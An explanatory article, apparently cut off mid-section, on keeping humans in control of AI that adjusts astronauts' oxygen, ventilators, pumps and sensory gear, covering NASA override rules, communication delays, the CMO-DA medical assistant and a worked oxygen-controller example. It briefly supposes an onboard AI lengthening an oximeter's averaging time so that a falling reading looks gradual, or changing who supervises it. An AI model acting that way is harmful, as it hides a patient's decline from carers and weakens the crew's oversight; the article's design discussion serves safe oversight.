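# Human Oversight of AI That Controls Crew Medical and Sensory Equipment in Spaceflight and Remote Operations

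## Equipment, people and communication links

Crews in space depend on equipment that supplies their oxygen, treats them when they fall ill and, increasingly, shapes what they see and hear. Software can adjust much of this equipment. Human oversight here means the arrangements that let a person approve, stop or undo these adjustments. Submarines, polar stations and other remote posts face a similar problem, because they have few doctors and often a poor communication link home.

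In a hypothetical case, a crew member on the way to Mars has a lung infection and breathes extra oxygen through a mask at two litres a minute. Her pulse oximeter, a finger clip that shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen her blood carries, has fallen to 88 percent, where a healthy person usually shows 95 or more. The onboard AI, software that interprets data and recommends or makes changes without help from Earth, proposes doubling the flow. It may well be right, but a cold finger can give a false low reading, the oxygen supply is finite, and oxygen that leaks from a mask into a sealed cabin raises the risk of fire. The physician best able to weigh all this is on Earth, and radio signals take ten minutes each way, so an answer would take at least 20 minutes.

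Nobody has publicly reported flying an AI authorized to turn that valve. But the valve, the mask and the finger clip are ordinary equipment, and NASA already has software on the ground that gives medical advice to a stand-in crew.

### What software can change

The equipment falls into two groups. Medical hardware monitors, supports or treats a crew member's body, and ranges from pulse oximeters to ventilators, machines that breathe for a patient. Sensory hardware is worn or implanted and alters what a crew member sees, hears or feels, including the sense of balance. The table shows what software can generally access in each kind of device. AI control of any of these devices aboard a spacecraft remains hypothetical.

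| Equipment | Settings within reach of software | What a wrong setting can do |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen supply | Flow, concentration | Leave the patient short of oxygen, or drain the supply and enrich the cabin air |
| Infusion pump, which pushes a drug or fluid into a vein | Rate, dose, stopping | Overdose the patient, or interrupt a drug the patient needs |
| Ventilator | Size and rate of breaths, pressure, share of oxygen | Injure the lungs, or let carbon dioxide build up |
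| Pulse oximeter or other monitor | Alarm limits, averaging time | Hide a decline, or sound so many alarms that people ignore them |
| Suit display or goggles | Brightness, layout, choice of what to show | Cover a hazard or a warning |
| Hearing device | Amplification, noise suppression | Mute an alarm or a crewmate's voice |
| Balance aid, which uses vibration or weak currents | Strength, timing | Produce a false sense of tilt, or nausea |

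A change to a monitor can harm a patient as much as a change to a pump, though indirectly, because people and other machines act on the reading. In the oxygen case, an AI that only lengthened the oximeter's averaging time would make a sudden fall in oxygen saturation look gradual.

Some equipment aboard the International Space Station today comes close to these categories. In a June report, NASA (2026) described the astronaut Sophie Adenot setting up ultrasound hardware called EchoFinder-2, with a tablet and a camera, for a study of veins. For a study of balance, another crew member, Williams, wore goggles that recorded his eye movements while he responded to images from a computer program that his colleague Meir ran. Software therefore determined part of what Williams saw, but only for a short time, in an experiment, with a crewmate running the program.

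The station has also hosted IVGEN Mini, a machine that makes intravenous fluid. The fluid must meet American pharmaceutical standards for acidity, salt content, sterility and particles. SpaceWar reported that no crew member will receive any of the fluid from the demonstration.

### Who is responsible for what

Four people could claim authority over the oxygen decision. The commander is the crew member with authority over the crew and the conduct of the mission. The crew medical officer is a crew member who gives medical care as part of the job, and may be an engineer with some weeks of medical training rather than a physician. The flight surgeon is the physician, usually on the ground, responsible for the crew's health. The flight director leads the mission control team and makes its operational decisions, with the flight surgeon as medical adviser.

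Their interests overlap but differ. The medical officer can see that the patient's hands are cold. The flight surgeon knows her history and what the infection is likely to do next. The flight director has to consider how much oxygen the vehicle carries for everyone. The commander has to consider whether the patient and a busy medical officer can still do the work that keeps the ship running.

A station crew orbiting Earth can reach a doctor almost at once, receives fresh medicine every few weeks and could be home within hours, as Jacobs points out in *NASA and Google developed an AI medical assistant to keep astronauts healthy*. Usually the crew medical officer examines the patient and writes up the findings, and doctors on the ground read them and send advice. This pattern weakens farther from Earth, and NASA calls the shift of medical work from the ground to the crew "Earth-independent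 medical operations". *Intelligent Systems to Support Crew Health and Performance During Earth-Independent Medical Operations*, a page from Ejenta, a company that supplies health-monitoring software to the NASA effort, raises the possibility that the patient is the crew medical officer. The person who should check the AI's proposal would then be the one being treated.

### Four degrees of machine authority

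"AI control" can mean very different degrees of authority, and much of the disagreement about it ends once people say which one they mean. There are four degrees in the oxygen mask example.

When the AI only *advises*, it displays a proposed flow of four litres a minute, and the medical officer decides whether to turn the valve. The AI cannot turn the valve itself, but it has some influence because it selects which readings the officer sees and which explanation comes first.

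Under *act after approval*, the AI can move the valve only after a person agrees. This required approval is called a confirmation step.

*Act unless vetoed.* The AI announces that it will raise the flow in, say, two minutes, and goes ahead if nobody objects.

Under *act and then report*, the AI raises the flow at once and informs the crew. People can still override the system, meaning they can stop, reverse or replace what it is doing, but only after the change has begun.

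The biggest difference in this list is between approval and veto, because a missing reply blocks the change under approval but allows it under veto. Suppose the medical officer is asleep, or a loose cable keeps the message from reaching her. The patient stays at two litres of oxygen if the change needs her approval, but goes to four if it happens unless she vetoes it. Neither outcome is necessarily safe. If the low reading was real, the approval rule has kept the patient from getting needed oxygen. If a cold finger caused a false reading, the veto rule has let a mistake through.

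An AI can also have different degrees of authority over a single device. A designer might let the AI raise oxygen flow to a ceiling and then report, but require approval before it lowers the flow, because too little oxygen usually harms a patient sooner than too much. People can also give approval in advance. A standing authorisation permits a defined action under defined conditions, so a flight surgeon could use one to govern a change that happens while she is out of contact. A closed-loop controller, which measures a quantity, compares it with a target and adjusts treatment by itself, needs this kind of permission to work.

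### The link to Earth and the link to the machine

"Out of contact" normally means that a crew cannot communicate with Earth. The link between the crew member and the onboard AI matters just as much for oversight, and it can fail separately.

In another hypothetical case, an astronaut on Mars is five kilometres from a habitat whose computer monitors her suit's oxygen and cooling. Radio signals cover that distance in about 17 millionths of a second, so delay is not a problem, but a ridge between her and the habitat could block them. The habitat might then have a good connection to Earth but none to her. At another time, she and the habitat might be in constant contact while Earth has no contact with either.

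If the link to Earth fails, the crew loses access to a flight surgeon, but an astronaut can still reject what the AI proposes. If the link between her suit and the habitat fails, she can no longer approve or veto anything the habitat's computer does, and the effect depends on where the software runs. A controller inside the suit would keep working, with her as its only possible supervisor. If the controller were in the habitat, the suit would stop receiving its commands and would need a fallback state, the setting a device adopts when its sensors, its controller or its link to a supervisor fail. An AI that works without a connection to Earth solves the problem of the doctor being far away, but not the problem of a ridge blocking the suit's link to the habitat.

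### How long a message takes

A radio message to Mars travels at the speed of light, 299,792 kilometres a second, so it takes *d* / 299,792 seconds to cover a distance of *d* kilometres, and a reply takes at least as long again.

The distance between Earth and Mars changes as both planets orbit the Sun. Earth is between 147 and 152 million kilometres from the Sun, and Mars is between 207 and 249 million. The planets are closest when they are on the same side of the Sun, with Earth at its farthest from the Sun and Mars at its nearest. They are then 55 million kilometres apart (207 minus 152), and a signal takes about 3 minutes one way. They are farthest apart when they are on opposite sides of the Sun and each is at its farthest from it. The distance is then 401 million kilometres (249 plus 152), and a signal takes a little over 22 minutes. A question and its answer therefore take between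 about 6 and 44 minutes in total, which matches the maximum of roughly 44 minutes that Ejenta gives.

Over the longest distance, one exchange takes 44 minutes, not counting time to think. When taking a patient's history, each question depends on the previous answer, so five questions asked one at a time would take 3 hours and 40 minutes.

Communication delays are much shorter at the Moon. Light takes 2.6 seconds to make the round trip of 384,000 kilometres each way. Ejenta expects delays of 5 to 14 seconds for NASA's Artemis missions to the Moon, so the rest must come from relays, routing and processing. A doctor can still hold a conversation with 14-second pauses, though it is tiresome.

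Contact with Mars also breaks off completely at solar conjunction, when the Sun stands between Earth and Mars. Radio signals then have to pass close to the Sun, where hot ionised gas distorts them, and controllers of robotic missions usually stop sending commands for about two weeks rather than risk a garbled one. Conjunctions occur about every 26 months. Earth moves round the Sun by 0.986 degrees a day and Mars by 0.524, so Earth gains 0.462 degrees a day and needs about 780 days to gain a full circle. Long-stay mission plans have the crew wait on Mars until the planets are well placed for the journey home, so the crew would live through at least one conjunction. A relay spacecraft well off to the side could carry signals round the Sun, but none is in place.

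*Doc-in-a Box*, a set of slides from NASA and Google (Garcia, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025), describes a scale of independence for the crew medical officer. At the far end is "total autonomy", during a communications blackout, when mission control knows nothing of the case and cannot advise. The medical officer then decides alone and takes responsibility for the decision.

### The Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant

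Those slides describe an early version of the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant (CMO-DA), which NASA and Google built as a proof of concept. *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space* (Kelly, 2025), written by a Google vice president, presents it as support for a crew medical officer or flight surgeon when a crew has no direct contact with doctors on Earth, so in the terms above, it advises. According to Jacobs, the original version runs on Google's cloud platform, Vertex AI, and accepts speech, text and images, and NASA owns its source code.

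The system uses large language models, programs that generate text from patterns in very large amounts of earlier text. Garcia and colleagues adapted them with medical literature on spaceflight and divided the work among several models. A manager model assigns tasks to others that act as nurse, pharmacist, laboratory technician and imaging specialist. The team intended the system to draw on vital signs, ultrasound images, notes and laboratory results, as well as data on cabin air, water quality, radiation, exercise and diet. The cabin data would be useful for the patient with the oxygen mask, because the right flow depends partly on the state of the cabin.

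The main published test was an objective structured clinical examination, a medical-school format in which examiners watch a candidate deal with a simulated patient and mark the performance against a checklist. *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation (OSCE) of an Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Nelson, Al and colleagues, 2025) describes three cases. A volunteer played the crew medical officer and worked with the tool, which went through the history, physical examination, possible diagnoses and plan of care. Three physicians marked its performance: an anaesthesiologist who also works in pain medicine, an obstetrician-gynaecologist, and an internal medicine specialist who is an astronaut. The tool scored 88 percent on an ankle injury, 80 percent on ear pain and 74 percent on flank pain (pain in the side between the ribs and the hip).

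Press accounts, including Jacobs's, reported these as figures for "diagnostic accuracy", but Nelson and colleagues call them scores. Jacobs also reports that the panel judged the initial examination, history, reasoning and treatment advice together. A score of 88 percent on such a test most naturally means 88 percent of the available marks on one case, not that the tool would correctly diagnose 88 of every 100 injured ankles. Nelson and colleagues report no set of repeated cases from which to calculate that rate. Garcia and colleagues give a range of 77 to 88 percent "accuracy vs. physician" without explaining why its lower end is three points above the flank-pain score.

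Nelson and colleagues also report strong agreement among the scorers, based on correlations between 0.74 and 0.9996. A correlation shows that two people's marks rise and fall together. One scorer could mark every item 20 points lower than another and the two would still correlate perfectly, so these figures don't show how closely the marks themselves matched. The test used Llama 3.1, an open model that Meta released in 2024. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are best read as a record of one early version.

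In their abstract for the same talk (2025), Nelson and colleagues report that the tool did better on the diagnostic part of the marking scheme than on its treatment recommendations, and that it sometimes struggled with complex cases that needed more context. They describe these results as preliminary. Their slides include a standard pyramid diagram from medical education, with factual knowledge at the bottom, then interpretation of cases, then demonstration in a simulation, and at the top performance in practice, which covers what happens to real patients. An examination of this kind belongs on the simulation level.

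### Versions without a network, and ultrasound

A crew can't reach an AI medical assistant in a distant data centre during a communications blackout, so Garcia and colleagues moved theirs onto hardware that a crew could carry. They report replacing a model of 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour) with one of 24 billion, to fit a rugged portable server. They chose the server to match the specification of Spaceborne Computer, a line of commercial machines that the station has carried. They found that models of modest size "perform quite well".

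Red Hat, a software company whose tool RamaLama runs the models locally, says that a fully disconnected version now works on the ground twin of the Spaceborne Computer aboard the station. *Red Hat's open-source AI may become an all-important tool for astronauts* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on this offline testing in July. Red Hat looks ahead to a "final push" to the station, but says NASA's leadership has yet to see a demonstration and evaluate further use. Ejenta is more guarded, calling the assistant a prototype that nobody uses for operational decisions and saying that NASA is not developing in-flight software. Because Red Hat is a supplier with reason to be hopeful, it is safer to describe the work as a ground test on hardware that resembles what has flown.

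The other line of work connects the assistant to a medical device. In a demonstration at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston, the CMO-DA led a person acting as medical officer through a simulated case of flank pain. It helped collect data, reach a diagnosis and set out treatment options, and it assisted with an ultrasound scan to check whether a kidney stone was the cause. Ejenta says one of the component models can guide an untrained user through a scan of the kidneys or bladder.

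Le (2026), in *NASA Human Research Program's Continue Using of AI Technology*, reported in May on integrating a hand-held probe, the Butterfly iQ3, with real-time diagnostic functions during a simulated mission. Le describes "autonomous execution of complex medical diagnostics", where "autonomous" means without help from Earth. The software gives guidance, but someone still has to hold the probe. Flank pain had received the lowest of the three examination scores, so imaging was a sensible addition. However, Le gives no accuracy figures, and how much the scan improves the advice remains unknown.

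### A robot that fetches the equipment

A project reported in late October 2026 uses AI software to control a robot. *NASA, Google test AI-powered medical robot for deep space missions* (Dille, 2026) described it as a proof of concept for the Moon and Mars. The robot would mostly do housekeeping, such as moving cargo, organising tools and securing compartments, and would switch to medical support when a crew needed it. The developers train its control models on Google's cloud computers and have it practise movements in simulation first. Once trained, the models can run on small low-power devices without a connection to Earth, according to Infobae's *Google y la NASA desarrollan un robot* (2026).

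In the only published result, the robot located and moved a medical bag with an 85 percent success rate in early laboratory trials, according to Jim Kelly of Google, quoted in TechRadar's *Google is building NASA a robot doctor*. The number of attempts isn't given, and 170 successes in 200 tries would be far better evidence than 17 in 20. Even at face value, the figure means the robot failed at a simple task about one time in seven. If a medical task required three steps of equal difficulty, and success at each were independent, the robot would complete all three only about 61 percent of the time.

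Google plans to keep people in charge of the robot. Kelly says it would follow simple voice instructions under the astronauts' "direct supervision and command", and would take vital signs or perform simple ultrasound scans under a medical officer's strict guidance. In TechRadar's example, an astronaut with severe back pain asks for a scan. The robot brings the equipment and helps to position it, and the medical officer reads the images and decides what to do.

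No software controlled a treatment in these trials; the assistant made recommendations and the robot carried items. Jacobs reports that later versions of the CMO-DA should take in live data from onboard medical devices, but that alone would not let them control the devices. The patients were simulated, so the advice had no effect on anyone's health. Ankle, ear and flank complaints like those in the trials also usually leave time to think, whereas a failing oxygen supply may not. The results give some reason to expect competent diagnostic advice aboard a future ship, but they cannot show whether the AI in the opening case should adjust the oxygen, or who should be able to stop it.

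There are three positions on who should decide what the equipment does. The first gives the final say to the crew, who are with the patient, can check the equipment by hand and will bear the consequences. The second lets an automatic controller act within limits that people set in advance, because some emergencies develop faster than a person can respond. The third requires approval from doctors and controllers on Earth, who have more expertise and data than any crew can carry and who are not ill, exhausted or short of air.

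## The case for giving the crew the final say

The plainest reason for letting the crew decide is that their lives depend on the equipment. In the oxygen case, the wrong flow could kill the patient, and a fire fed by leaking oxygen could kill everyone aboard. A flight surgeon who chose that flow would lose a patient but would not be in physical danger. The crew may still choose wrongly, but being at risk gives them a claim to choose which risk to run, much as a patient on Earth may refuse a treatment that her doctor recommends.

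The crew can also notice what the sensors miss. If the AI receives only an oxygen saturation reading of 88%, it cannot tell whether the cause is a cold finger or a failing lung. The medical officer can warm the patient's hand, move the clip to an earlobe, look at the colour of her lips and ask how she feels.

Designers write software for the situations they can imagine, but a long mission will probably produce a few faults that nobody foresaw. A crew can try something that appears in no procedure, such as joining two hoses that were not designed to fit together.

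Having the final say means that the crew can stop or reverse a change, and that no machine or distant official can overrule them. They don't have to make every adjustment by hand, and might still let a controller make a hundred small corrections a day.

### The human-rating rules

NASA has written much of this thinking into human rating, its certification that a space system is acceptably safe to carry people and lets them use their abilities. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (HEOMD-003 Revision B; Bayt, 2024) sets out the rules for missions beyond low Earth orbit, except for the Orion capsule and its rocket, which come under older rules.

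Under requirement 5.3.1, the crew must be able to monitor, operate and control the spacecraft and its subsystems where that ability is necessary to carry out the mission or would prevent a catastrophic event or an abort (a forced early return). Catastrophic events include the death of a crew member. One of Bayt's reasons for the rule is that crews often improve a system's performance, but he doesn't expect them to control every part directly. Nobody could operate the individual valves that feed propellant to an engine, so designers can supply a throttle that moves many valves at once.

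Under Requirement 5.3.2, the crew must be able to manually override "higher-level" software, the kind that starts an abort or changes the spacecraft's mode or configuration. The requirement applies only when switching to manual control will not itself cause a catastrophic event. If a computer is flying a manoeuvre too fast for any human, for example, engineers need not provide a manual override partway through, though the exception doesn't forbid one.

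NASA-STD-8719.29, a standard for NASA's crewed missions more generally, uses almost the same words in requirement 4.4.2, with the same exception (NASA, 2023). *HR-42*, an entry in NASA's handbook for software engineers, repeats the wording. Because both sets of rules come from one earlier NASA document, they amount to a single policy, and their agreement adds no independent support.

The 2023 standard adds a definition of "crew" as anyone aboard trained to monitor, operate or control any part of the system, so the power to override does not belong to the commander alone. The standard also requires automation in one case: during launch, the system must start an abort by itself when it detects an impending catastrophic failure, because people would react too late. NASA still wants the crew and ground control to be able to start an abort, since they will probably have more data than the automatic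 system.

Engineers have argued about manual control for decades. NASA slides on the history of the rules show that the agency gradually relaxed them for ascent. In 1998 it wanted crews to be able to take control in every phase of flight. By 2008 it allowed an exception for the part of the climb through the atmosphere where heat and stress on the vehicle leave no useful room for manual steering. Crews on the Saturn rockets and the Space Shuttle could steer during ascent, but none ever did. The same slides describe a planned survival mode for Orion that would need no computer for communication, control of essential power or breathing, which is the function closest to that of a medical device.

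All these rules guarantee the crew a means of control, but not the final say. Requirement 5.3.3 in Bayt gives people elsewhere, probably in mission control, the ability to operate the spacecraft under the same three conditions. Neither requirement ranks the crew above the ground. If the medical officer turns the oxygen down and the flight surgeon turns it back up, both have used a capability that the rules protect. Requirement 5.2.10 favours the crew somewhat more, because functions that keep people alive must work without any contact with Earth, and designers are to aim to make critical functions fully independent of outside control.

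### Automated systems in the July 2026 standard

Another standard, NASA-STD-3001 Volume 2, is closer to medical hardware. It covers vehicles, habitats, suits and related equipment that the crew uses, and NASA (2026) approved Revision F on 14 July. Its chapter on crew interfaces gives the human operator "ultimate authority" over automation. In almost all cases, people should be able to override an automated system or shut it down.

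Fourteen requirements put this into practice. An automated system must show its current state, health, settings and a projection of what comes next, and must announce mode changes in any safety-critical operation. It must make clear whether the person or the machine should act. The operator must be able to override it safely and take control after a failure. Software that recommends actions must show the reasons for them and their likely consequences, and must alert the operator to any problem it can't handle. If the system prompts a person to take over and nobody does, it must remain safe, which in practice requires a fallback state.

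These requirements date from 2023, and NASA does not list them among its July changes, so they are not a response to the AI systems of the past year. NASA also suspends all fourteen when the time to effect (the time between a fault and the harm it causes if nobody acts) is too short for a person to intervene successfully. The requirements use the term "human operator" throughout, which can include someone on the ground.

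In line with the argument about sensors, the same standard separately requires that the crew be able to trigger emergency responses by hand, without relying on a display, in case they see an emergency that the system has failed to detect. A fixed button on a panel would meet this requirement.

Of NASA's rules, those for spacesuits come closest to covering equipment that acts directly on the body. The wearer must be able to choose the suit's pressure from a set of fixed levels, but both the wearer and remote operators must be able to adjust its temperature. For stays of more than 12 hours in a pressurised suit, there must be a way to give the wearer medication. NASA also expects that on the Moon, algorithms in the suit may do most of the health monitoring that doctors on the ground would otherwise do.

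### A ventilator and a pump under these rules

None of the requirements above mentions ventilators or infusion pumps, so applying them to either device takes some interpretation. An onboard AI that could adjust both is still hypothetical.

A ventilator that delivers air at too high a pressure can kill its patient, and a crew member who can lower the pressure can prevent that death. This meets the second condition of requirement 5.3.1, so the crew would need controls. The patient depends on a portable ventilator as completely as on the cabin air, so it would be strange for a programme to exclude it from the requirement on the grounds that it is equipment and not a subsystem of the spacecraft.

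The throttle is a good model for those controls. Nobody can work a ventilator's valves by hand for every breath, but a medical officer can set the rate, pressure and oxygen concentration. The AI choosing these settings would be the higher-level software, and the circuit that delivers each breath would keep running underneath it.

This distinction matters most for the exception in 5.3.2. If "override" means switching the ventilator off, a patient who can't breathe unaided will die within minutes unless someone is ready to take over. Returning to the last settings that a person approved is far safer, because the machine keeps breathing for the patient. Whether it is safe to stop a pump depends on the drug. Stopping an opioid painkiller is usually safer than letting the pump deliver too much, but stopping a drug that maintains the patient's blood pressure can make it collapse.

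| What the rules ask for | Ventilator | Infusion pump |
|---|---|---|
| Show the present and expected state | Pressure and oxygen now, hours of battery left | Rate now, time until the syringe is empty |
| Allow a safe override | Return to the last approved settings and keep delivering breaths | Stop or hold the rate, depending on the drug |
| Let a person take over after a failure | A bag that someone can squeeze by hand | A syringe that someone can push by hand |
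| Stay safe if nobody takes over | Hold safe settings and sound an alarm | Use a setting chosen in advance for that drug, and sound an alarm |
| Survive one accidental action | One knock can't stop the breaths | One knock can't empty the syringe |

The last row comes from requirement 5.2.4 in Bayt, under which one accidental action must not cause a catastrophe. This requirement is in tension with easy override, because a button cover that prevents accidental presses also slows a crew member who needs the button.

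The exception for cases where switching to manual control is dangerous also has a loophole, because the danger depends largely on how engineers build the device. A manufacturer could sell a ventilator that stops when someone disconnects the AI, then claim the exception because disconnecting it would kill the patient. Supporters of crew authority should insist that designers first look for a safe way to hand over control, and claim the exception only if they can't find one. The 2026 standard supports that reading because it requires a *safe* override.

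Other rules suit medicine less well. NASA says that only a person may restart an autonomous robotic system after an emergency stop. That is sensible for a robot carrying a medical bag, but a ventilator that waited for a person to restart it could suffocate an unconscious patient while her crewmates slept. Although a ventilator probably doesn't count as a robotic system, the example shows the danger of applying rules for robots to all equipment that runs software.

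A note on piloting in the 2023 standard applies better here. NASA does not count it as manual control when the crew can only choose among options that the automatic guidance offers. By the same reasoning, an AI that let the medical officer choose only between three, four and five litres of oxygen would not have given her control. She must also be able to choose a flow the AI did not offer, such as two and a half litres, or take the mask off.

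### Gemini 8

In March 1966, Neil Armstrong and David Scott docked the Gemini 8 capsule with an uncrewed target vehicle called the Agena, the first docking in orbit. NASA's *Gemini's First Docking Turns to Wild Ride in Orbit* reports that just before the crew passed out of radio range, mission control advised them to turn off the Agena's attitude control if it went wild. The joined craft soon began to roll. Armstrong stopped the roll with the capsule's main manoeuvring thrusters, but it returned immediately.

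One of the capsule's thrusters was firing erratically, but the crew suspected the Agena. Scott switched the Agena's controls off and on without success, and then they undocked. Without the Agena's mass to slow it, the capsule spun faster, approaching one turn a second, and the astronauts' vision blurred. They could not turn off the thrusters one by one, and they were in danger of losing consciousness, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Gemini VIII's Near Disaster* (2021). Armstrong shut down the whole thruster system and stopped the spin with a separate set of thrusters meant for re-entry.

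The Gemini VIII crew used almost three-quarters of the re-entry thrusters' propellant. Mission rules required a landing at the next opportunity once a crew had activated those thrusters, so the flight, planned for three days, ended in under 11 hours. NASA's *Gemini Program Mission Report Gemini VIII* (1966) attributes the malfunction to an electrical short in the control system, but according to a later NASA account, investigators found no conclusive cause. Engineers afterwards added a master switch so that crews could turn off individual parts of a faulty system.

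This is about as good a case for crew authority as spaceflight offers. The trouble began when nobody on the ground could help, and when a tracking ship came into range, its communicator learned of the emergency from the astronauts. The advice they had received in advance concerned the wrong vehicle. On the other hand, the crew seem to have made the same mistake, and undocking made the spin worse. (A second account from NASA has Armstrong working out from the low fuel reading that the fault was in his own capsule before he undocked.)

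The Gemini 8 case applies only partly to medical equipment. The fault was in the wiring, so the crew had no AI's judgement to reject. The spin was also obvious, whereas a patient with too much opioid in her blood may just look asleep. The lesson that carries over best concerns the design of the off switch. Armstrong could stop the bad thruster only by giving up all the others, which ended the mission early. If a pump delivers three drugs and has a single switch, a medical officer who wants to stop the painkiller must also stop the drug that supports the patient's blood pressure. She needs a separate control for each drug, and a second way to deliver the ones that the patient can't do without.

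### Skylab 4

In the other incident, the astronauts of Skylab 4 accidentally opened a circuit breaker for the wrong control system as they prepared to return to Earth in 1974. NASA's *Usability, Workload, & Error* (2023) describes how, unaware of the mistake, they found that they could not turn their capsule to the right attitude for re-entry. They switched to a manual backup, which saved them. NASA blames the position and labelling of the switches, and calls this a design-induced error.

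Supporters of crew authority can fairly cite the rescue, but the crew were recovering from their own slip, and there is no sign that the automatic system would have failed if they had left it alone. This is perhaps a closer parallel to medicine than Gemini 8. A tired medical officer who meant to stop one drug and stopped another would see the patient get worse for no apparent reason. A manual backup could help her, as it helped the astronauts, even before she found the mistake, though better labels might have prevented the trouble.

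Both crews came home after these in-flight incidents, but two rescues can't show how often people make matters worse by intervening. Answering that requires experiments.

### When the patient cannot decide

The argument from risk is harder to apply when the person most at risk is unconscious, because a sedated patient on a ventilator can't override anything. The usual reply is that the patient can decide before the flight what treatment she would refuse and who should speak for her. The crew can also agree on an order of succession, so that a named deputy takes over if the medical officer falls ill. If the commander is the patient, the crew needs a new commander and perhaps someone else to make decisions about her treatment, since the person best able to run the ship may not be the best person to monitor a ventilator.

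Partial incapacity is harder to deal with. Low oxygen dulls judgement, often without the person noticing, so a commander with a failing lung may insist that she is fit to decide. Someone else has to be able to declare her unfit. If the crew agreed to transfer her authority whenever her oxygen reading fell below 80 percent, a false low reading caused by a cold finger could remove her from command. An AI that adjusted the oximeter could also change its own supervisor by mistake. It would be safer to use a test that doesn't depend on the disputed equipment, such as the agreement of two crewmates or her failure to answer simple questions.

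NASA's rules allow for times when the crew is absent. Bayt accepts that there will be times when nobody aboard is available to control the spacecraft, and suggests that mission control could do so instead. Near Mars, the communication delay could make that useless in an emergency, and the equipment would have to keep the patient safe by itself until somebody woke up or came back. The equipment therefore needs a good fallback state even if the crew has the final say.

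### When only two people are aboard

An order of succession can't be longer than the crew, so a small crew is more likely to have nobody available to answer the AI. Suppose each healthy crew member is unavailable a third of the time, because they are asleep or outside, independently of the others. In a crew of two with one patient, nobody can answer the AI a third of the time. In a crew of four with one patient, all three healthy members are unavailable at once (1/3)³ of the time, or about 4 percent.

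Real crews would not match these figures. Three healthy people can bring the gap close to zero by sleeping in turns, but a single carer cannot. Some causes also affect everybody at once. Bad cabin air, for example, may confuse the patient, her deputy and her deputy's deputy in the same hour.

An alarm can wake the carer for each decision, but after several broken nights her judgement may be worse than the machine's. It is more practical to let a controller make small changes overnight under a standing authorisation and have her review them in the morning. She still has the final say, but doesn't use it during those eight hours.

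### When the commander has no medical training

Defenders of crew authority would divide the decision. The commander delegates treatment to the medical officer and keeps control of what affects the whole ship. Few defenders would want the commander to have the last word on treating a lung infection, because a commander may be a pilot or an engineer who knows less about ventilators than the software does.

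The oxygen case shows why the commander can't withdraw completely. If the mask draws on a tank, doubling the flow from two litres a minute to four uses another 2,880 litres a day. That is nearly what five adults consume, at roughly 600 litres each, and much of it will leak into the cabin. The medical officer can judge whether the patient needs the extra oxygen, but the commander has to judge whether the ship can spare it and how much enrichment of the cabin air is tolerable.

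The medical officer and the commander could settle most of this in advance. The medical officer might act alone up to four litres a minute for a day, and need the commander's agreement beyond that. This would work even if the commander didn't understand the infection, although the explanations NASA requires from software that recommends actions would help both of them. The two would still have to talk to each other, and somebody would have to settle any disagreement at the limit. Whatever powers the law gives a commander, a crew would benefit from practising that conversation before the flight.

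A commander can delegate to a machine as well as to a person. For example, she could let an automatic controller keep a patient's oxygen saturation between 92 and 96 percent without asking her first. Her position then looks much like that of someone who wants automatic control within fixed limits, but the two differ on whether the crew may cancel the permission at any moment, even when cancelling it is a mistake. A defender of crew authority has to allow this, except in the case that NASA's rules exempt, where switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe.

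## The case for automatic control within fixed limits

Checking an oximeter every 15 minutes means 96 checks a day, and saturation can still drop to a dangerous level between checks if a mask slips or mucus blocks an airway. On a small crew, the medical officer also has other work and needs sleep, and she may be the patient herself. A machine can take a reading every second for months, which is the main reason for letting it make the adjustments.

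People still make the medical decisions under this arrangement, mostly in advance. A physician or the medical officer chooses a target and a set of limits, and a closed-loop controller makes each adjustment within those limits without further approval. The crew can usually override it. A supporter of this view might still want some limits to be hard to cancel, because a patient whose judgement is impaired by lack of oxygen could otherwise switch off the protection she needs.

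Ventilators have long regulated their own valves to deliver the oxygen concentration a clinician chooses. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation*, a 2020 review, distinguishes this from physiological closed-loop control, which regulates something in the patient, such as oxygen saturation, and so takes over part of the clinician's work. Physiological closed-loop control doesn't necessarily require AI. The controller described below needs only one line of arithmetic, though an onboard AI might propose its target.

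### How the loop works

The loop begins with a sensor, here the pulse oximeter on the patient's finger. A person has set a target saturation, say 94 percent. Software subtracts the reading from the target to get the error, so a reading of 88 percent gives an error of 6 percentage points. A formula called the control law turns the error into a new oxygen flow, and an actuator, here a motorised valve, delivers it. The extra oxygen reaches the blood, the sensor takes another reading, and the cycle repeats.

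Engineers limit how much oxygen the valve can deliver and how fast the flow can change. Alarms alert a person when the controller can't reach its target or detects an unreliable sensor reading. If automatic control has to stop, the device switches to its fallback state, which might be the last flow a person approved.

A common control law is the proportional-integral formula:

*u* = *u*₀ + *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ*S*

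Here *u* is the new flow, *u*₀ is the flow at the start, and *e* is the error. *S* is the sum of past errors, each multiplied by the time it lasted (in continuous form, the integral of the error over time). The constant *K*ₚ sets how strongly the controller reacts to the present error, and *K*ᵢ sets how strongly it reacts to the accumulated error.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The patient starts at two litres a minute with a saturation of 88 percent. *K*ₚ is 0.2 litres a minute for each percentage point of error, and *K*ᵢ is 0.1 litres a minute for each point that persists for a minute. The controller acts once a minute. Each extra litre a minute eventually raises this patient's saturation by three points, and half of the remaining rise occurs each minute.

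| Minute | Reading (%) | Error | Proportional part | Integral part | New flow (litres a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.0 | 6.0 | 1.20 | 0 | 3.20 |
| 1 | 89.8 | 4.2 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 3.44 |
| 2 | 91.1 | 2.9 | 0.59 | 1.02 | 3.61 |
| 4 | 92.6 | 1.4 | 0.29 | 1.52 | 3.81 |
| 8 | 93.7 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 1.88 | 3.95 |

At the start the formula gives 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.2 litres. A minute later the error has shrunk to 4.2 points, but the integral part now adds the six points of error from the first minute, so the flow becomes 2 + 0.2 × 4.2 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.44 litres. As the patient improves, the proportional part shrinks and the integral part replaces it. Without the integral part, her saturation would level off at about 90 percent, because the flow would stay above two litres only while some error remained.

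The flow settles at four litres a minute, the same rate the AI proposed in the opening case. But here the controller reaches that rate in stages, and it would have stopped earlier if the patient had needed less.

### When the clip slips

Suppose this controller must keep the flow between two and five litres a minute and may raise it by no more than 1.5 litres a minute in any one minute. None of these limits affected the flow described above.

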